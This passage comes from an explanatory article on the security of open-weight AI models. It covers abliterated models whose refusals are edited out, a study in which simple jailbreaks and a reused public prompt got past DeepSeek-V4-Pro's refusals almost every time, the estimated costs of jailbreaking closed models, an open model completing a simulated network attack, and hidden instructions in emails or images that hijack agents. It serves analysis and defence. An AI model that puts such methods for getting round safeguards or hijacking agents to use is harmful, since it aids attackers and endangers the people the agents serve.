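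Developers can also use open models in defences. In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A small company can use a filter like this with its chatbot without sending customers' messages to anyone else. An attacker can also download the filter and practise against it, as Kolter's team did with Llama Guard on the day of its release.

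### Attacking the open model itself

Someone who wants harmful help has less need for transfer attacks if a capable open model will provide it. They can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, or download a version that someone else has already modified. Such versions are often called "abliterated", which usually means that the weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse in *CTC Sentinel*, published by the counterterrorism centre at the US military academy, treats these versions as a problem in their own right.

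Attackers often don't need to change a model's weights to get past its safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject area. The researchers estimated that the three attacks required about 15 minutes, 45 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike the models in Nikolić and colleagues' tests that lost much of their accuracy when jailbroken with PAIR.

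The researchers who tested DeepSeek used its official interface throughout, so an attacker would have done just as well if DeepSeek had never published the weights. Their result is therefore not evidence about open weights. Closed models can have the same weakness. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

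The quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model and shared on social media. It worked 100% of the time without changes. Struppek and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are riskier because a developer can't patch copies already downloaded. That is true, and it is the strongest argument against publishing a dangerous model. But being able to patch a closed model helps only if the company does it. DeepSeek could have fixed the flaw before releasing the new model, or put a filter on its own service, and evidently did neither well enough.

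All this weakens the case that open models are dangerous because of transfer, and strengthens the case that they are dangerous because users can remove their refusals. A policy written to stop transfer attacks would hardly affect someone who runs an abliterated model at home, and evidence that transfer has declined would not show that open models have become safer.

### Why transfer still matters

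An attacker can replace a closed model with an open one only if the open one is good enough for the job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Open models still trail in tests of hacking ability, despite a headline in The Next Web saying that they have caught up. NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. It got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

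Kimi K3 completed the whole attack at least once. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the two agencies judged the model able to attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it network access. The test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded network. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, and the two best did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

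A criminal who can manage with Kimi K3 has little need to get past Claude's safeguards, but one who needs Claude's greater ability still does. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This depends on the closed models' safeguards holding. If an attack developed on an open model gets past them, the attacker gains those abilities early and the preparation time shrinks. Transfer therefore becomes less useful to attackers as open models catch up.

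The safeguards sometimes fail even against attackers who don't use transfer. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past them about half the time when given ten attempts.

The size of the gap doesn't matter for attacks on AI agents. Someone who hides instructions in an email wants to hijack the agent that reads it, and the victim has already chosen that agent's model. The attacker gains nothing from downloading an uncensored model except practice, because that model has no access to the victim's mailbox or bank account. The same is true of a merchant who alters a product photo to fool other people's shopping agents, or someone who wants a platform's moderation model to pass a forbidden picture.

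In these cases the attacker often gets only a few attempts and may never see the result, so it is hard to improve an attack by querying the target. An attack prepared on an open model avoids both problems if it transfers. Altered images now transfer far more often than computed suffixes.
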